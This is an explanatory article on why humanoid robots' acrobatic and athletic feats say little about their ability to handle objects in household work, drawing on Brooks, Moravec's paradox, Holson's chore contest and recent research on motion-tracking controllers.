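Brooks calls this mistake confusing performance with competence. In a 2017 essay on errors in predicting AI, he gave the example of a person who says a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park. We would expect that person to know roughly how far someone can throw a frisbee, and that nobody eats one. A program may produce the same caption without that knowledge. Brooks repeated the point after a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, telling Scientific American that one good performance "fools us" into crediting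 a machine with a person's general competence.

Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics startup Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, including him, are bad at judging what is impressive in robotics. He said that picking up a Coke can "turns out to be very, very difficult".

### What the robot has to predict

Dancing is simpler for a robot than most other tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything," Brian Machado, chief executive of Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI. To land a flip, a controller has to manage the robot's own body, whose weights, lengths and motors engineers can measure. The floor matters only as something to push against. Robots often fall when the floor shifts or gives way, as Shehata's did whenever it danced on soft foam.

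A can behaves differently depending on what is in it. To lift one between two fingers, each finger must press with a force N large enough for friction to hold the can's weight:

N ≥ mg / 2μ

Here m is the can's mass, g is 9.8 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the fingers grip the metal. The table uses assumed but realistic values.

| Can | Mass | Friction μ | Minimum force from each finger |
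|---|---|---|---|
| Full and dry | 0.36 kg | 0.5 | 3.5 newtons |
| Full and wet | 0.36 kg | 0.2 | 8.8 newtons |
| Empty and dry | 0.014 kg | 0.5 | 0.14 newtons |

The full, wet can needs over 60 times as much grip force as the empty, dry one, and the two may look almost the same. If the robot always squeezes hard, it could dent the empty can's thin walls. If it starts gently and adds force when the can slips, it has to detect the slip. It also has to find the can, reach it without knocking it over and put its fingers on opposite sides.

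A simulator has to reproduce all of this for a robot to practise in it. The comparison below includes a towel because much household work involves cloth.

| | Doing a flip | Lifting a can | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves besides the robot | Nothing | The can and any liquid in it | The whole cloth |
| Numbers that give its position | None | 6 | About 1,200 |
| Contacts that matter | Feet or hands on the floor | Fingertips on thin metal | Fingers on cloth, and cloth on itself and the table |
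| What differs between attempts | Small errors in the robot's parts, and the floor's friction | Place, weight, wetness and dents | Size, fabric, creases and starting shape |

Describing where a can is takes three numbers for its position and three for its orientation. A towel modelled as a grid of 20 by 20 points, with three coordinates each, takes 1,200, and even that is a crude model of cloth.

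Randomly varying the simulated physics during training works well for a flip, because the same landing can be good enough with a slightly heavier leg or a slightly slipperier floor. It works less well for cans, because a grip strong enough for a full, wet can may crush an empty one. The robot has to work out which kind of can it has, for example by lifting it slightly and sensing the load on its wrist, and then adjust its grip.

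A robot can also avoid much of this difficulty if people remove the variation first. Unitree modelled each Gala weapon in advance, so the robots practised with the objects they would hold. Machines in bottling plants handle thousands of cans an hour because every can arrives full, in the same place and at the same angle. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) similarly contrasts a production line, where people can arrange for parts to arrive in predictable positions, with a family home. Picking up a can is therefore hard for a robot only in the usual sense of picking up any can, wherever somebody left it.

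This makes the comparison slightly unfair, because the Gala flip took place on a known stage, while we imagine the can in an unknown kitchen. A backflip on a beach or between parked cars would be much harder than one on a stage, and the recent falls on playing fields and steps suggest that the robot might fall. But this is still the comparison that matters to an employer, because most work happens in varying conditions and most performances in fixed ones.

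Mistakes are also harder to recover from when an object is involved. A robot that lands a little crooked still has the same body and floor, and its reference motion still applies. A can that slips may roll under the table, and the robot then needs a new plan. Jonathan Roberts, in *Beyond Spectacle*, considers recovering from such mistakes the hardest part of practical tasks for a humanoid, since the robot must recognise that something has gone wrong and then decide what to do.

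### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a broader mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. He wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". People now call this Moravec's paradox.

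Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years sensing and moving, so the brain does both very well and without apparent effort. Abstract thought is recent, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because we aren't yet good at it. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) offers a similar explanation and adds that because we handle objects without conscious thought, we can't write down how we do it. An instruction like "pick up the knife" helps only a listener who already knows how to pick up a knife.

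Moravec's paradox fits the can better than the backflip. Moravec argued in 1988 that it is harder to give machines the perception and mobility of a one-year-old than the ability to reason, so acrobatic robots seem to be evidence against him. Perhaps a one-year-old's mobility includes noticing the toys on the floor, which many performing robots don't do. But anyone who took the paradox as a forecast that machines would stay clumsy was wrong about running, dancing and flips.

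Another reason to doubt that the paradox is a law is that people remember the surprising cases. Multiplication is hard for people and easy for computers, while picking up cans is the reverse. But sorting identical parts on a conveyor belt is easy for both, and forecasting the weather a month ahead is hard for both, and these cases don't seem paradoxical. Showing that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, would require comparing tasks that weren't chosen because they were surprising, which Moravec's examples don't do.

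Another reason is that the tasks that are hard for machines keep changing. Computers in 1988 were poor at recognising speech and faces, and now they do both routinely. A law about minds and machines should still hold when researchers collect more training data.

Physical Intelligence accepts something close to this second objection and attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. Machines learned language from the text on the web, but the web contains almost no record of the forces involved in washing a greasy pan, so they didn't learn to do that. On this view, the backflip became easy because simulated practice and recordings of people could stand in for data from real robots, whereas nothing substitutes as well for real data on handling objects.

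This seems to me the best explanation of the paradox, though the company has an interest in it because it sells the idea that its data will close the gap. It also better explains the order in which robots learned skills than evolution does. A backflip is hard for people partly because it takes strength and nerve and a failed attempt can break a neck, whereas a robot in simulation can fail a million times without harm.

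Even if these doubts are right, a viewer can't infer from a robot's flips that it can do jobs. That inference requires human difficulty to be a good guide to machine difficulty. Enough exceptions would make it an unreliable guide, even if no law reverses the order of difficulty. Both objections are compatible with there being many exceptions.

### Brooks on touch

In his 2025 essay, Brooks argues that the missing data is touch data, and that companies training humanoids mainly on videos of people's hands are collecting the wrong kind.

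Brooks's most vivid evidence comes from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. She tries again after the researchers have anaesthetised her fingertips. She can still see, and can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, but she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles it once she has one, and takes about four times as long. Brooks cites a review of Johansson's work, which estimates that the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with some 1,000 at each fingertip. Some of them detect the tiny vibrations an object makes when it begins to slip.

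Detecting a slip quickly limits how far a can falls. If a grip supplies only half the friction needed to hold the can, the can falls with half the acceleration of gravity. A person who had to see the slip before reacting would need about a fifth of a second, and the can would drop nearly 10 centimetres in that time. Halving the reaction time would cut the drop to about 2.5 centimetres.

Brooks also argues that machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language all began with signals that engineers had already learned to capture in a useful form. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound wave a listener needs. Image networks borrowed their structure from studies of vision in cats and monkeys, and language models start by splitting text into words and word fragments. Nobody has a comparable way to record a touch, store it and play it back to someone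 else. Brooks thinks that without one, training a network on huge amounts of video won't produce dexterity, and he expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

The historical part of Brooks's argument is weaker than the evidence about matches. Speech systems such as Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 have learned from the raw sound wave since 2020, so at least some of the hand-designed processing of the audio was unnecessary. Brooks could answer that the important step is recording the sound, and that touch has no equivalent of the microphone.

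Most robots learn to turn current sensor readings directly into an action. Brooks suspects that people instead follow a plan made of subtasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. If he is right, more data of the right kind would not be enough without a different way of learning.

### A contest made of chores

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set a test of the argument in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of fifteen tasks that are easy for people but that he thought were beyond the methods of the time. Brooks, who then worked with Holson at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, endorses the list in his essay. Holson wrote that he chose chores because people really care about robots doing them, and because a sports competition for humanoids had disappointed him.

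Holson first described a method that already worked, in which a person steers a robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times and a network learns to imitate the recordings. This had produced good videos of laundry folding, even though a towel can take many shapes. But folding a towel is forgiving. The robot needs little force at the wrist, can use hands that only open and close, can see whether it has gripped the cloth, and can be off by 1 to 3 centimetres. Holson designed his tasks so that those conditions would not apply.

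Entrants had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing a task by itself in no more than ten times the time Holson took. The table lists the tasks and who had done them by January 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
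| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: nobody |
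| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence announced its ten tasks on 22 December 2025, about three and a half months after the challenge. Its robot also peeled an orange, but the company didn't count that task because the robot used a tool, which the rules forbid. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with eleven tasks, probably by including the orange. Holson later kept open a stricter version of the key task, in which somebody drops the key into one of the robot's hands and the robot turns it in the lock using only that hand. Physical Intelligence's robot had picked the key up from a table.

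The company took its existing model, already trained on many robot tasks, and trained it further on each new one. Most tasks took less than nine hours of recordings. For the sock, the researchers recorded 176 successful examples in about eight hours, according to Understanding AI, or just under three minutes per example, including any failures and resets.

To test whether the earlier robot training mattered, Physical Intelligence gave the same further training to a standard model that had learned only from images and text.

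| | Average success rate | Average share of the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on many robot tasks | 52% | 72% |
| Model trained only on images and text | 0% | 9% |

That is good evidence that practice on other tasks helps a robot learn a new one, at least when both involve handling objects. It fits the view that Moravec's paradox comes from a shortage of data. But the comparison shows only that some robot data is much better than none, not how much would be enough for reliable work.

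Physical Intelligence's 52 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, so some may have worked nearly every time and others rarely. The company doesn't give the number of attempts, and it says it didn't do everything it could to raise the rate. Holson's medals reward a single good clip, so a medal proves that a robot can do the task but doesn't show much about how often it succeeds. Physical Intelligence deserves credit for publishing its rate, which few makers of acrobatic robots do.

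The robot was also slow. Understanding AI reports that it took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. If a chore takes a person one minute and the robot eight, and only about half the robot's attempts succeed, it needs about 16 minutes per success, not counting the time somebody spends cleaning up the failures.

### What the results mean for the argument about touch

Physical Intelligence's robot had no force sensors, which Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot can do with cameras and a simple gripper. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints a passage, apparently by Holson, in which he also concedes that he was wrong to think that turning a sock or handling a key would need a hand with many fingers.

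A camera on the wrist can record some of the visible effects of force. The gripper's rubber bends when it squeezes something, and a knife dents the bread it presses on. A network trained on hundreds of such examples can learn to estimate roughly how hard the robot is pressing. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second could also detect the can from the earlier example slipping after about 3 millimetres, if it had a clear view and the software reacted at once.

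This counts against the strongest form of Brooks's position, that robots can't learn such tasks without touch. His more careful claim, that videos of robot hands doing one task don't generalise beyond it, holds up better, since the robot needed new recordings for every task. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, but she took about four times as long as normal, while the robot without touch took 4 to 10 times as long as a person. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since grippers and cautious operators also slow a robot down. But it suggests that touch may matter more for speed and reliability, which employers pay for, than for whether a task is possible at all.

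In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Hausman argues that intelligence has always been the bottleneck in robotics, because more than a decade ago robots could already clean an entire house if a person steered them. This is a fair reply to Brooks, since the operators felt little or nothing of what the robots touched. But the reply is limited because operators use a lifetime of touching things to interpret what they see on the screen, and they know what a full can weighs before lifting it.

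His own company's results also show that the hardware isn't always good enough. Physical Intelligence says its robot could not hang the shirt because the gripper is too wide to fit inside a sleeve, and could not peel an orange without a tool. A steadier program wouldn't have solved either problem. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* relays a claim by the Chinese firm Star Motion Era that its robot has since peeled an orange with its hands alone, in 1 minute 47 seconds. The article gives no success rate and reads like a company announcement, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

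Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, according to Scientific American. He thinks the remaining obstacles are reliability and safety. The sock robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and he estimates that each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data. Eight hours of recording would become 80 (two working weeks), then 800 (about five months).

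### The harder list

In January 2026, Holson published fifteen more tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, because companies had finished most of the old ones over a year sooner than he expected. He now describes robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". Several of the new tasks, such as catching a thrown egg or hammering a nail flush with the wood, require speed, which none of the first fifteen did. Others need two hands and judgement, like sorting five playing cards while holding them. The longest is putting a cover on a duvet, for which the robot may take 46 minutes. Holson dropped his rule against speeding up the videos, joking that it was impossible to enforce, but he still wants them uncut.

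As of early September 2026, more than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. No later claim seems to have attracted public attention, although a company could be quietly working on a solution, as Physical Intelligence presumably was before its December post.

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, sprinting robots beat the human record while others struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026). A hotel event at the same games gave each robot 30 minutes to take luggage to a room, restock towels and bottled water, clear the dirty linen and make the bed, according to Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026). Making a bed is also the bronze task in Holson's bedroom event, which includes the decorative pillows and requires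 the robot to work autonomously. The hotel event allowed people to steer the robots remotely, for half the weight in the scoring, so a made bed there isn't necessarily the work of the robot's own software.

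## Whether copying human motion helps robots handle objects

A robot that makes a bed has to bend, reach and step sideways without falling over. A tracking policy keeps a robot upright through any movement it can follow, so engineers could take the policy behind a dance and give it bed-making movements instead. A person could supply those movements live, or software could work them out from images of the bed. This is the strongest argument for treating the demonstrations as progress towards work, and several research groups have tested parts of the approach.

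### One program balances, another decides

The design has two layers. The upper layer decides what the robot should do next. It can be a person wearing a virtual-reality headset, a route planner, or a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the apple on the plate", and outputs movements for the robot. It usually learns a task from recordings of a person steering the robot.

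The lower layer, the tracking policy, turns a description of the next movement into joint targets. Its inputs contain nothing about the apple. The upper layer uses camera images to detect where the hand went and can command a different movement.

If the apple is 10 centimetres further away than usual, the upper layer commands a longer reach. Stretching the arm shifts the robot's centre of mass forward, so the lower layer moves the hips back to compensate. A VLA that controlled every joint would also have to learn to compensate this way, and one bad command could make the robot fall.

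The robot may stumble if the upper layer commands a movement unlike any the lower layer was trained on, a problem Liao and colleagues call the planning-control gap. They add that it is hard to choose how often the upper layer should replan, because infrequent replanning slows the robot's reactions, while constant replanning may keep it from settling on one way round an obstacle.

### Steering a model of walking

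Liao and colleagues, whose *BeyondMimic* method was used to train Shehata's dance, tried to avoid the gap by putting both jobs into one network (*Science Robotics*, 2026). According to the preprint, they chose varied walking motions from two public motion-capture collections and trained policies to track them. They ran these policies in simulation under varied physics, recorded the body's motion and the policies' commands, and distilled the recordings into a single diffusion model.

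A diffusion model starts from random numbers and gradually removes the noise until the result resembles its training examples, as many image generators do. This one uses the robot's last few moments of movement to generate the body's positions for the next 16 time steps, along with the motor commands that should produce them. Because it generates positions and commands together, it is less likely to plan a movement that the robot can't carry out.

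The team steers the model with a cost function, a formula that gives undesirable futures a high number and good ones a low number. At each of 20 rounds of noise removal, the program works out which small change to the predicted movement would lower the cost, and makes that change. A new goal needs a new formula but no new training. For walking to a waypoint, the cost at each predicted moment is

cost = (1 − e^(−2d)) × d² + e^(−2d) × v²

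where d is the distance to the waypoint in metres and v is the robot's speed. At 2 metres, the distance term has 98 per cent of the weight, so the robot heads for the waypoint. At 10 centimetres, the speed term has 82 per cent, so it slows down and stops. For joystick control, the cost is half the squared difference between the predicted velocity and the one the joystick requests. For obstacles, it rises steeply as any part of the body nears an object.

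Controlled by the model, a real Unitree G1 walked to waypoints, went around obstacles and followed joystick commands. A motion-capture system in the room supplied the obstacles' positions and improved the robot's estimate of its own position, and the model ran on a laptop-class graphics chip outside the robot.

The published success rates come from 50 runs of each test, apparently all in simulation. The model stayed upright in every 15-second walk with a shove each second, and it followed a sequence of joystick commands in 80 per cent of runs. A version that predicted joint angles instead of body positions succeeded in 72 per cent of the walks and none of the joystick runs. Errors in joint angles add up along a limb, so a 3-degree error at the hip shifts a foot that is 60 centimetres from the hip by about 3 centimetres.

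These results are good evidence of transfer between whole-body movements, since nobody recorded a person walking to those waypoints. But the robot didn't pick anything up or do any other dexterous work, and the diffusion model learned only from walking. Liao and colleagues also report that the model has trouble switching between very different skills and often gets stuck in the current one.

They observed that the diffusion model left the robot mostly still when it fell or ran into the safety frame, so a person could set it upright again. This matters for working near people, because policies trained directly with reinforcement learning often thrash about in such situations.

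### SONIC, a much larger tracker

In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA kept the layers separate and tried to make the lower one follow almost any human movement. They started with about 700 hours of motion capture. After converting it to the G1 and removing movements such as climbing stairs and sitting, they had 611 hours, or more than 100 million frames. About a fifth of the clips show dancing or combat, and about 8 per cent show people handling objects or using tools. The largest network has 42 million adjustable parameters and took a week to train on 128 graphics processors.

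In simulation, this network followed 99.6 per cent of movements of kinds it had not been trained on. A network with 1.2 million parameters followed 98 per cent, so the larger network failed about a fifth as often. On a real G1, the larger network completed 123 of 124 motions with one attempt at each, which suggests it would succeed at least about 96 per cent of the time on similar motions.

However, "completed" is a loose standard for a robot that has to pick things up, because an attempt failed only if the trunk, a hand or a foot was more than 25 centimetres too high or too low. The average position errors on the real robot, which are a better guide to practical work, were about 22 millimetres for the upper body and 54 for the feet. Going by Holson's estimates, the tracker alone would be about accurate enough to fold a towel but not to turn a key. An upper layer with cameras can reduce the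 error by commanding a slightly different movement.

### What passes between the layers

In SONIC, the upper layer's message is a "universal token", a string of 64 numbers that each have 32 possible values. Any of three small networks, called encoders, can produce it. One takes planned joint angles for the robot, another takes a person's posture, and the third takes only the positions of a person's head and hands, plus planned leg movements. Training pushes all three to produce nearly the same token for the same movement, so the tracker can work from any of these inputs.

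A person can steer the robot's whole body with a headset, two hand controllers and two ankle trackers. If the person uses only the headset and hand controllers, a separate planner supplies the leg movements. It generates 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement at a time and can revise it ten times a second. The robot can also copy a person on video, or follow movements that another model generates from text or music.

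Luo and colleagues trained the tracker to cope with imperfect commands by randomly shifting the target movements by up to 5 centimetres horizontally. They also dropped an 11-kilogram object on the robot from above head height, and the robot kept its balance and carried on.

For autonomous work, the team connected the tracker to NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, and trained that model on operators' recordings of each task. The table gives the results, with 95 per cent lower bounds calculated from the number of trials.

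| Task | Recordings | Successful trials | Success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an apple on a plate | 300 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 72% |
| Pick up a carrot | 3,900, shared among 13 objects | 15 of 20 | 75% | 54% |
| Pick up a "scrub", probably a brush | The same 3,900 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 78% |
| Open a bin by its pedal | 200 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 39% |
| Put a drink can in a pedal bin | 1,000 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 30% |
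| Put a drill in a box and carry the box to a shelf | 300 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 39% |

The can task is the best argument for the layered design. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can with one hand, walks to the bin, stands on one leg while pressing the pedal with the other foot, and drops the can in. If the five steps were equally hard and failed independently, a 60 per cent success rate would mean that each worked about nine times in ten. A robot that could only stand at a table couldn't do this task. Pressing the pedal also requires the kind of balance that dance and martial-arts routines demonstrate.

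But the tracker doesn't control the fingers. For the whole-body tasks, the VLA outputs a 64-number token and 14 finger-joint angles, and the angles bypass the tracker. The 611 hours of human movement therefore taught the robot to bring its hand to the can, while the grip came from the VLA and the recordings made for these tasks. The recordings for the can task included drink cans, so the object was not new to the VLA. For the carrot and the brush, the team varied the robot's starting position and the height of the table, which ranged from 61 to 76 centimetres.

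Luo and colleagues also trained the VLA to send the tracker explicit body postures instead of tokens. Success fell from 75 to 60 per cent for the carrot, from 70 to 20 per cent for the pedal and from 60 per cent to zero for the can. They think small errors in the postures caused large errors in movement, which is the planning-control gap again. A robot with an excellent lower layer can therefore still fail every time if the upper layer sends it poor commands.

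### Lifting a box and opening a drawer

Engineers can also train a tracking policy on a movement that involves an object. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues had a real G1 lift a box this way. The 15 minutes in the title is the training time for a walking controller on one graphics card, and the tracking policies needed four cards. The training mostly followed Liao and colleagues' method. If the policy also had the same inputs, it had no information about the box's position, so the box had to be where it was in the reference motion. For the real-robot tests, the paper includes pictures of the lift but no success rate.

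Human movement can help in training even if the finished robot doesn't follow a reference motion. In *DreamControl*, Kalaria, Harithas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model of human movement to generate examples of a task, then trained a policy by rewarding it for resembling the examples and for completing the task. They say this allowed reinforcement learning to find solutions that it couldn't find alone.

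In the follow-up *DreamControl-v2*, Harithas, Kwak and colleagues (2026) generated the examples directly in the G1's proportions. An engineer gives the model a text prompt, such as "open the drawer", and a point the right wrist must reach at a given moment. For comparison, the researchers also generated human movements and then retargeted them to the robot, which tended to move the hand off the handle. Only 4 to 8 per cent of those examples passed the automatic checks, against 68 per cent with the new method.

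The finished policy receives the object's position and orientation instead of a reference motion to follow. Harithas and colleagues consider this necessary for autonomy. In simulation, the policies succeeded in 91 to 100 per cent of 100 randomised trials on each of eight skills, including picking, pouring, wiping and opening a drawer.

These trials were easier than the same chores would be in a kitchen. The simulator gave the policy the object's exact position, the objects' positions varied by only about 10 to 20 centimetres, and the hands could only open or close. Opening the drawer by 5 centimetres counted as a success. The researchers also ran the skills on a real G1, but they show those results in a video and give no success rates.

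Their most useful experiment compared two collections of human movement clips. With one made up of walking and simple pick-and-place movements, the policies succeeded in only 3 per cent of trials at opening a drawer and at squatting to pick something up. When the researchers added about a fifth more clips, mainly of people using things like drawers and cupboards, the success rate rose to 86 per cent. Ordinary picking and punching worked about 98 per cent of the time with either collection.

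So the kind of movement a robot copies matters a great deal. Even copying a large amount of walking didn't prepare the robot to open a drawer, and there is little reason to expect backflips to do better. The comparison also supports copying human motion, because the improvement came from recordings of people, converted to the robot's body.

### Pushing a cart without copying anyone

In *ForPC*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the layered design to a task found in hospitals and warehouses, but without copying human motion. They first trained a walking controller in simulation while random forces pulled at the robot's palms and its arms changed position. They then froze the controller and trained a task policy on top, which adjusts the requested walking speed and makes small corrections to the arms, waist and legs.

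The task policy relies on an estimate of the forces at the hands because two hands on one handle can easily push against each other. A separate network infers these forces mainly from the joints' movements and torques. When the G1 pushed a 15-kilogram load sideways without the estimate, about 85 per cent of the hands' horizontal effort cancelled out, by the team's measure. With the estimate, about 61 per cent did.

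The team then had four versions steer the cart along a winding route in simulation, with 640 trials for each version and load.

| Version | Success with 15 kg | Success with 25 kg | Typical distance from the route with 25 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking controller alone, trained with forces on the hands | 89.1% | 76.6% | 27 cm |
| Ordinary walking controller plus task policy, no force estimate | 90.6% | 89.1% | 16 cm |
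| Ordinary walking controller plus task policy with force estimate | 93.8% | 95.3% | 7 cm |
| Controller trained with forces on the hands, plus task policy with force estimate | 100% | 100% | 7 cm |

With the lighter load, the lower layer alone got the cart to its destination almost nine times in ten, but it took about 50 per cent longer than the full system. It also often strayed from the route, which would be a problem in a corridor. The last two rows show that practising with forces on the hands made the lower layer more reliable. SONIC's training included pushes to the robot's body and shifts in its centre of mass, but the published list of disturbances has no load in the hands.

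On a real G1, the full system pushed loads of up to 30 kilograms at 0.5 metres per second through a narrow passage and on to a transfer station. After a worker swapped the load there, the robot continued with the same software. Zou and colleagues give no success rate for the real robot. They also settled everything but the load beforehand, including the cart model, a fixed grip, a visual marker on the cart and a map of the building. Pushing a cart is therefore a good early job for a humanoid, because nearly all the difficulty is in the legs, the arms and the forces between them.

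### How much of the difficulty is left

The lower layer handles the difficult job of keeping the robot upright while it reaches, carries and stands on one leg. It turns almost any request from the upper layer into a balanced movement. This doesn't make the upper layer's output shorter, since SONIC's token has 64 numbers, more than the 29 joint targets it replaces. The training is also reusable. Luo and colleagues used one tracker for all their tasks, and new tasks needed only new recordings for the VLA.

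Copying human motion helps most if the robot has to squat, climb over something or use its feet. It helps much less at a workbench or on a flat warehouse floor, where an employer could avoid most of the balance problem by buying a robot with wheels.

Copying human motion mostly leaves out the hands. A tracker can get the palm to within a few centimetres of a can, but gripping the can is still just as difficult. Zou and colleagues' robot estimated the forces on its hands without touch sensors, which is some evidence against Brooks's view that robots need touch data. But those forces were large and acted on a rigid handle held in a fixed grip. The estimates were off by 4 to 8 newtons, far more than the total force needed to grip an empty can.

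Each new object also requires many recordings. Luo and colleagues made 300 for each of their 13 objects. At that rate, and at one minute per recording, a shop with 500 products would need 2,500 hours of recording. The true figure would probably be lower, since a VLA that has learned 13 objects should learn the next one faster, but Luo and colleagues don't report results for any object they identify as new to the VLA.

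Zou and colleagues similarly argue that general motion trackers lack the precision and awareness of objects that handling them requires. Researchers have added policies that take the object into account, but these often need a reference motion for each task and cameras around the room to locate the object, neither of which would be available to a robot moving a cart along a new route.

### Separating the tracker's share

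SONIC's success rates of 60 to 95 per cent measure the whole system. Trials are scored strictly as pass or fail, so the rates don't distinguish a fall, which would count against the tracker, from a missed grasp, which usually wouldn't. The test comparing tokens with explicit postures used the tracker in both versions, so it can't show what the tracker adds.

Luo and colleagues compared their tracker, SONIC, with a specialist controller, OpenHomie, but only at walking and running. In simulation at speeds of up to 5 metres per second, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. Most of that gap comes from speeds above 2 metres per second, where OpenHomie began to fall often. In a separate test at up to 2 metres per second, OpenHomie's best version stayed upright 95 per cent of the time. People walk at about 1.4 metres per second, so SONIC's advantage may be much smaller for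 a robot carrying boxes.

A fairer test would keep the robot, the VLA and the tasks the same and change only the lower layer. Three versions would be enough to start with:

- a tracker trained on everything, including dance and combat;
- the same network trained on the same amount of data with the dance and combat clips replaced by everyday movement;
- a walking controller trained without human movement but with forces on its hands, like the one Zou and colleagues used, plus a simple program to move the arms.

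Operators would have to make new recordings with each version, because the recordings depend on how the lower layer moves the robot. For a fair comparison, each version would get the same number of hours of operator time. An observer would then count falls and missed grasps separately.

The test would need about 150 attempts with each version, many more than usual, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 75 and 60 per cent. SONIC used 10 or 20 per task. At two minutes each, 450 attempts across three versions would take 15 hours, which is feasible for a laboratory that can train on 128 graphics processors for a week.

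If the first two versions did equally well, training on dancing and fighting would give the robot no advantage in these tasks over training on everyday movement alone. If the third version matched them, the robot wouldn't need to learn from human movement to keep its balance. The result would probably differ between tasks. The walking controller might well match the trackers at putting an apple on a plate, but a tracker trained on a wide range of movements should have the clearest advantage at the pedal bin, where the robot stands on one leg and aims with the other foot.

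## Athletic records and work results compared

Humanoid robots' athletic performance is improving fast, even if a flip is poor evidence of a robot's present ability to work. In August 2025 the winning humanoid in Beijing ran 100 metres in 21.50 seconds, and a year later the winner took 8.64 seconds. If robots are getting better at jobs at anything like that pace, it hardly matters that they are clumsy now.

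Testing this inference requires comparing how fast robots have improved at athletics and at work. The World Humanoid Robot Games, which Beijing hosted in both years, are a good source for this comparison. The 2026 Games had 30 sports events and 21 scenario events, which imitate work in places such as factories, restaurants and offices, according to CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026).

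### The athletic gains

Global Times' *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026) gives results from both Games, and CGTN (2026) gives the times for Beijing's separate humanoid half-marathon, held each April.

| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Improvement | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 2.3 times | 43.03 s |
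| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 2.8 times | 3:26.00 |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 3.2 times | 57:20 |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | 3.9 times | No comparable event |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | 3.5 times | No comparable event |

These are large gains for one year. Han Gang works on motion control at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics (X-Humanoid), which built the record-breaking sprinter Tiangong Ultra. He says in People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) that hardware largely determines how well a robot runs. Last year his team used joints with 300 newton-metres of torque, and stronger ones have since become common across the industry. He also credits lighter materials, better control and batteries that discharge faster.

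Part of the gain has less to do with engineering than with the number of teams, which grew from 280 to 666. The best of 666 teams would probably beat the best of 280 even if the typical robot had not improved. Results from a first edition are also easy to improve on. The sprint time is very unlikely to fall by the same factor again, because the 2027 winner would then finish in about 3.5 seconds, at an average of 104 kilometres per hour.

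### How the organisers weighted autonomy

In the 2026 half-marathon, some robots ran autonomously and others were remotely controlled. The organisers multiplied the remotely controlled robots' times by 1.2. A remotely controlled robot from the phone maker Honor crossed the line first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds. Its weighted time was 57:59, so it lost to another Honor robot that had run autonomously in 50:26.

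The autonomous robot was only 4 per cent slower over a 21-kilometre course with more than ten types of terrain, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Two robots are a small sample, but this suggests that good running robots no longer lose much time when they follow a road on their own, which is progress in perception as well as in running.

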